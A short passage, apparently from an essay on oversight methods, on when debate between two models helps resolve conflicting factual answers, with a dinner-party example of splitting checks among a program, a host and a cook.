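Debate could apply to any row in which two models give conflicting answers about a specific fact. It is less suitable for a hidden assumption, such as that the user owns a blender, because neither model has that information. The user can supply it immediately if asked.

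For the dinner party, a program could add up the oven times before anyone reads the plan. The host could then check the plan against what is in her cupboards, and a cook could check the instructions for the kidney beans. The cook would only have to answer the one question that needs her knowledge, and the host would answer several that the cook could not.
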